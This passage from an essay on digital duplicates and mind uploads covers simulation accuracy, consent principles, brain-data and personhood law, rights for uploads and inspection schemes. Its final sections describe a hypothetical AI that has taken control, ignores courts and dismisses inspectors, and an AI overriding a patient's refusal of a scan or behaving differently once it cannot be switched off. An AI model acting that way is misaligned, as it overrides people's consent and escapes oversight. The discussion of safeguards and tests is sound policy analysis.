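| Model that has read the interview | 69.4% |
| Model that has read the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation is about 92 per cent as accurate as people's own second attempts, but much of that accuracy doesn't depend on knowing the individual. Giving everyone the same answer would already score 59.3 per cent, about 20 points below people's second attempts, and the simulation closes two-thirds of that gap. When people played games for real money, the interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions at all. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a model can have a low average error while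 mostly describing a typical person.

Duplicates can be quite convincing in conversation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a duplicate of a teammate from ten years of messages and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. When the duplicate competed with a friend imitating the same person, the judges picked the duplicate as the real one in 7 of 10 rounds. Against the actual person, they picked the person in 13 of 20. Both results could easily be chance. The paper also cites 19 larger studies in which duplicates' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20.

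Players in the game have to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. This stops judges from asking what gift they gave the person for their last birthday. Like the language model trained on a diary, a duplicate would know the answer only if the gift appeared in its training data.

A duplicate is not an upload, because it learns from what a person has said and doesn't reproduce the brain processes that made them say it. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) notes that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons, so no company can currently be selling uploads of people. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* argues that a duplicate might still do some of the things people want from a longer life, such as keeping up a relationship, but accepts that it may not literally continue the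 person on the leading philosophical accounts.

### Permission to make a duplicate

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a principle that they hoped almost everybody could accept. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* treats it as a baseline checklist. Making and using a duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions:

- The person has given informed consent to its creation and continued use.
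- It does at least some good.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Its makers have taken suitable steps to limit the risks.
- Nothing about the situation calls for the real person to be there.

Danaher and Nyholm say only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate acceptable, so one that fails a condition might still be acceptable. But their idea of consent is demanding. People must know who is copying them and why. They should be able to try the duplicate before anyone else does, veto it, and withdraw their consent later. If someone died without agreeing, Danaher and Nyholm suggest waiting some decades before making a duplicate, much as copyright lasts for about 70 years after an author's death.

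The right to withdraw would have to change for uploads, because the right to stop a running upload has to belong to the upload. If a woman withdraws her consent to a chatbot, the company can delete it, and nobody suffers unless the chatbot is conscious. If she could do the same to an upload that had been awake for a year, she could order somebody's death.

In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (2026), Hurshman, Voinea and 21 colleagues, including Nyholm, looked for an international consensus. They base their framework on harm and proportionality. They include consent as "information permission", one of four supporting values alongside transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Each concern can carry different weight in medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

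This flexibility makes sense for chatbots. A museum that wants an interactive Jonathan Swift cannot ask for his consent, and it would be odd to hold the exhibit to the same standard as a copy of somebody's living ex-wife. For uploads, treating consent as one consideration among several would be dangerous, because a system that expected enormous benefits could always conclude that they outweighed a refusal.

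Some rules for duplicates are stricter. *Non-death loss and GenAI* recommends restricting chatbots that imitate how a living relative was before an illness such as dementia if the relative never agreed and nobody has valid authority to decide for them. That is a better starting point for uploads because it doesn't treat silence as permission.

### What existing law protects

Ordinary criminal law is the strongest protection against forced uploading. Destructively scanning someone who refused would be homicide, and opening their skull would be assault even if the scan itself were harmless. Secretly copying a brain from a distance fits these crimes less well, so newer laws about brain data could matter more there.

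In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a politician who had campaigned for the change, then bought a headset that records brain signals through the scalp. He complained about how Emotiv, the American company that made the headset, kept and used his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings and held that using such data for research requires a person's express consent.

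The ruling shows that a court can enforce a right to brain data against a foreign company. But the case involved a crude recording, and deletion would be a terrible remedy if the data were an upload.

The wording of brain-data laws may also leave a gap. In 2024, California added neural data to its privacy law, defined as information from measuring nervous system *activity*. The definition excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data, so it doesn't cover a duplicate trained on a person's messages. It may not cover a destructive scan either, because an electron microscope photographs the structure of a dead brain and measures no activity. Chile's amendment also refers to brain activity, although the same clause protects physical and mental integrity more generally. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding brain structure to the definition.

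UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and require consent for collecting and using neural data. It may influence national laws, but it is not binding, so nobody can sue a company for breaking it.

The European Union's general data protection rules let living people see the data that companies hold about them and, in many cases, have it erased. The rules don't cover the dead, so each country decides whether and how to protect their data. A destructive scan could therefore create the most detailed record of a person ever made and remove its main legal protection at the same moment, unless a court decided that the upload was the same living person.

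Likeness laws are aimed at imitation rather than forced uploading. Tennessee, for instance, extended its protection to people's voices in 2024, largely because musicians feared AI imitations. Such a law helps when somebody sells a fake song, but it's much less useful against a company that runs a stolen upload of an engineer on a private server, where nobody outside the company sees her face or hears her voice.

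### Would the law treat an upload as a person?

Several US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and go to court. Under Idaho's 2022 law, environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" in the state.

The sentence doesn't mention uploads or define artificial intelligence. An upload's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is human and only its hardware is artificial, and that nobody needs to *grant* it personhood because it has been a person since birth. The state could answer that engineers built the upload, that it runs on a computer as any AI does, and that the original has a death certificate. If those arguments failed, the state could still argue that the server is an inanimate object.

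The state would probably have the easier case at first, though it is hard to predict who would win. Utah's 2024 law is harder to get around because it forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. A human friend could set up a company to own the upload's server, but the upload could not sue if the friend turned against it.

Even the American constitution's ban on slavery might not protect uploads. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed a case brought on behalf of five captive orcas, ruling that the ban protects only persons. An upload would have a much better claim to be a person than an orca does, but a court would have to accept that claim before it considered how the upload's owner treated it.

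JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* explores a similar trap in the television comedy *Upload*. The hero is dying on a hospital trolley when he accepts a company's terms of service, which take away his legal personhood. The company then owns whatever he creates, and he cannot sue if it breaks the terms. Activists in the series campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded, but they might do better to campaign for people who have already been uploaded.

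Pressure for bans on AI personhood is growing. Digital Minds Newsletter reports that in early 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari called for a global ban, and a coalition of unions, faith groups and AI researchers demanded "No AI Personhood". There are good reasons to stop companies from blaming their chatbots for harm the companies caused. But lawmakers who want only to prevent this could exempt emulations of particular humans from a ban. They would then need a test to exclude digital duplicates from the exemption, since these may claim to be human just as fluently as emulations do.

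### Rights written for uploads

Other rights would be of little use to an upload that could not go to court. Legal standing could come with only some of the rights of human personhood. A legislature worried about copied voters, for example, could let uploads sue, own property and refuse editing without giving every copy a vote. Courts would also need to know which copy they were dealing with, which would be difficult if there were a thousand uploads of one engineer. The newsletter describes a proposal for an "Algorithmic Corporation" to deal with the same problem in AI agents, by making them identifiable so that courts could tell which one had caused some harm.

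A right not to be copied would protect people before the scan. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, argues for a version that covers interactive simulations, using an example from *Star Trek*. An engineer with legitimate access to a colleague's technical records asks the ship's computer for an interactive version of her. He develops feelings for it, and the real woman is furious when she finds out. Young argues that permission to hold information about someone doesn't include permission to build something that behaves like them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that scanned a patient's brain to treat her epilepsy could not then use the scan to run a simulation of her.

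Young's right is presumptive, so a strong enough reason could override it. This seems fair for satire or historical fiction, but uploads need a firmer rule because the copy may be able to suffer. The rule should also treat storing a copy differently from running one. An upload needs backups in case of fire, but someone who switches on a backup without permission has effectively kidnapped a person.

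Limits on replication would make forced uploading less profitable, which would protect people who have not yet been copied. If an employer could run only one copy of an engineer, kidnapping her would yield one worker instead of ten thousand. Bostrom and Shulman give another reason for limits. They point out that parents usually love their children, whereas companies and states may feel nothing for the minds they mass-produce. They conclude that regulators must prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives.

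Uploads can use a right to leave their host, or to move into a robotic or biological body, only if someone pays for the move. Before each scan, the host could be required to deposit enough money with an independent trustee to move the upload elsewhere. Otherwise, uploads might lose the right when their host went bankrupt, which is when they would need it most.

More control over their own hardware could also protect uploads. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, suggests that uploads should own their hardware or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. He adds that encryption and tamper-resistant chips might help. Encryption could stop a host from reading the thoughts of an upload that holds its own key, or stop a thief from running a stolen file. But neither encryption nor tamper-resistant chips would stop a host from cutting off the power, and a kidnapper who holds the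 key could use encryption to hide a victim from the police.

### One inspector or competing protectors?

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like child protective services. To preserve privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime it finds and then forgets the search, like the arms inspectors Shulman describes. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. An inspector with moral status would have to agree to lose those memories.

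The number of computers to inspect depends on how much computing power a mind needs. The 2026 memo discussed earlier estimated at least 10,000 H100 chips for one emulation. At about 700 watts each, those chips would draw 7 megawatts, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. If a mind needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second, a single chip might be enough, and inspectors would have to search ordinary offices and homes.

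Occasional inspections would also be far too slow to protect fast uploads. Suppose a company hides a prisoner in one of 1,000 server halls, and inspectors check 50 at random each month. They will take 20 months on average to find her. If she runs a hundred times faster than a brain, she will experience that as about 167 years. Monitoring every hall constantly would be quicker, but it would give the inspectors enormous power.

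Chomanski mainly objects to giving officials the power to supervise the people who make uploads. If we can't trust the makers, he sees no reason to trust the officials, because they are the same sort of people. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. A licensing system for creating uploads could end up serving the industry, and he doubts that voters would know or care enough to correct it.

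Chomanski prefers competing protection agencies, which uploads would pay from their earnings. Uploads could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. Agencies would have a reason to look for abuse, because every mistreated upload would be a potential customer. He thinks they might find secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. He presents this as a sketch.

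Competition works best for uploads that already have some freedom. A kidnapped engineer cannot hire a protection agency if her captor controls her messages or takes her earnings. The customer may also be someone other than the upload. In the television series, living relatives pay for the subscriptions, and the company can delete an upload if they stop paying.

Another of Chomanski's ideas might help her more. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, and keep part of the damages. The same rule could reward anyone who exposed a company for holding stolen uploads, including the company's own staff.

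His distrust of a single authority is still well founded, since a dictator could use an inspectorate with access to every mind to find or copy opponents. But competition alone could miss a prisoner nobody knew about, so inspection is still worth having. Several independent inspectorates could each have the power to enter any host and publish what they found, while uploads remained free to move between hosts. Then no corrupt inspectorate could hide abuse by itself. Each additional inspectorate would also be another possible source of stolen copies, however, so the memory-discarding inspector, or something like it, would be worth developing first.

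### Restraining a company, a state or an AI in control

Companies are the easiest to restrain because governments are more powerful than they are. Restraining a government requires independent courts, officials who refuse orders, or pressure from other countries.

| Measure | Against a company | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Strong, if police learn of the crime | Depends on independent courts |
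| Brain-data law | Fines and deletion orders | Weak if security services are exempt |
| Legal standing for uploads | Lets an upload or its representative sue | Works only if courts can overrule the government |
| Limits on replication | Remove much of the profit from a stolen worker | Need a treaty that rivals can verify |
| Encryption and self-owned hardware | Make spying and theft harder | The state can seize the hardware |
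| Inspection | Strong, if visits are frequent and unannounced | Needs foreign inspectors, whom the state can expel |
| Right to leave | Strong, if the host has paid in advance | Needs another country willing to take the upload |

None of these measures would restrain a system that had already taken control of the world. A court order matters only if someone can enforce it, and a system that ran the police and the data centres could ignore the order and dismiss the inspectors or dictate their reports. Uploads with a right to leave would have nowhere to go outside its control, and encrypting uploads' files would not help people it had not yet scanned.

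Protection against such a system has to come before anyone builds it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend setting up institutions that can regulate dangerous AI early in the transition to advanced AI, if not before. They also want several parties to jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI police or military force, so that nobody can use it to seize power. Both measures would make it harder for an AI, or a person commanding one, to gain enough power to ignore people's consent.

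Developers could also test whether an AI accepts a refusal that it considers foolish. In a simulation, a healthy patient might turn down a scan that the AI was certain would give her a thousand happy years. An AI that scanned her anyway would fail the test. Passing would not show that an AI would always accept refusals, because it might behave differently once people could no longer switch it off. Governments would therefore need the power to stop a project whose developers could not provide better evidence than a pass on such a test.

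They would also need to be able to use that power quickly. Almost two years passed between Chile's constitutional amendment and the ruling against Emotiv, and that case concerned one man's headset recordings.
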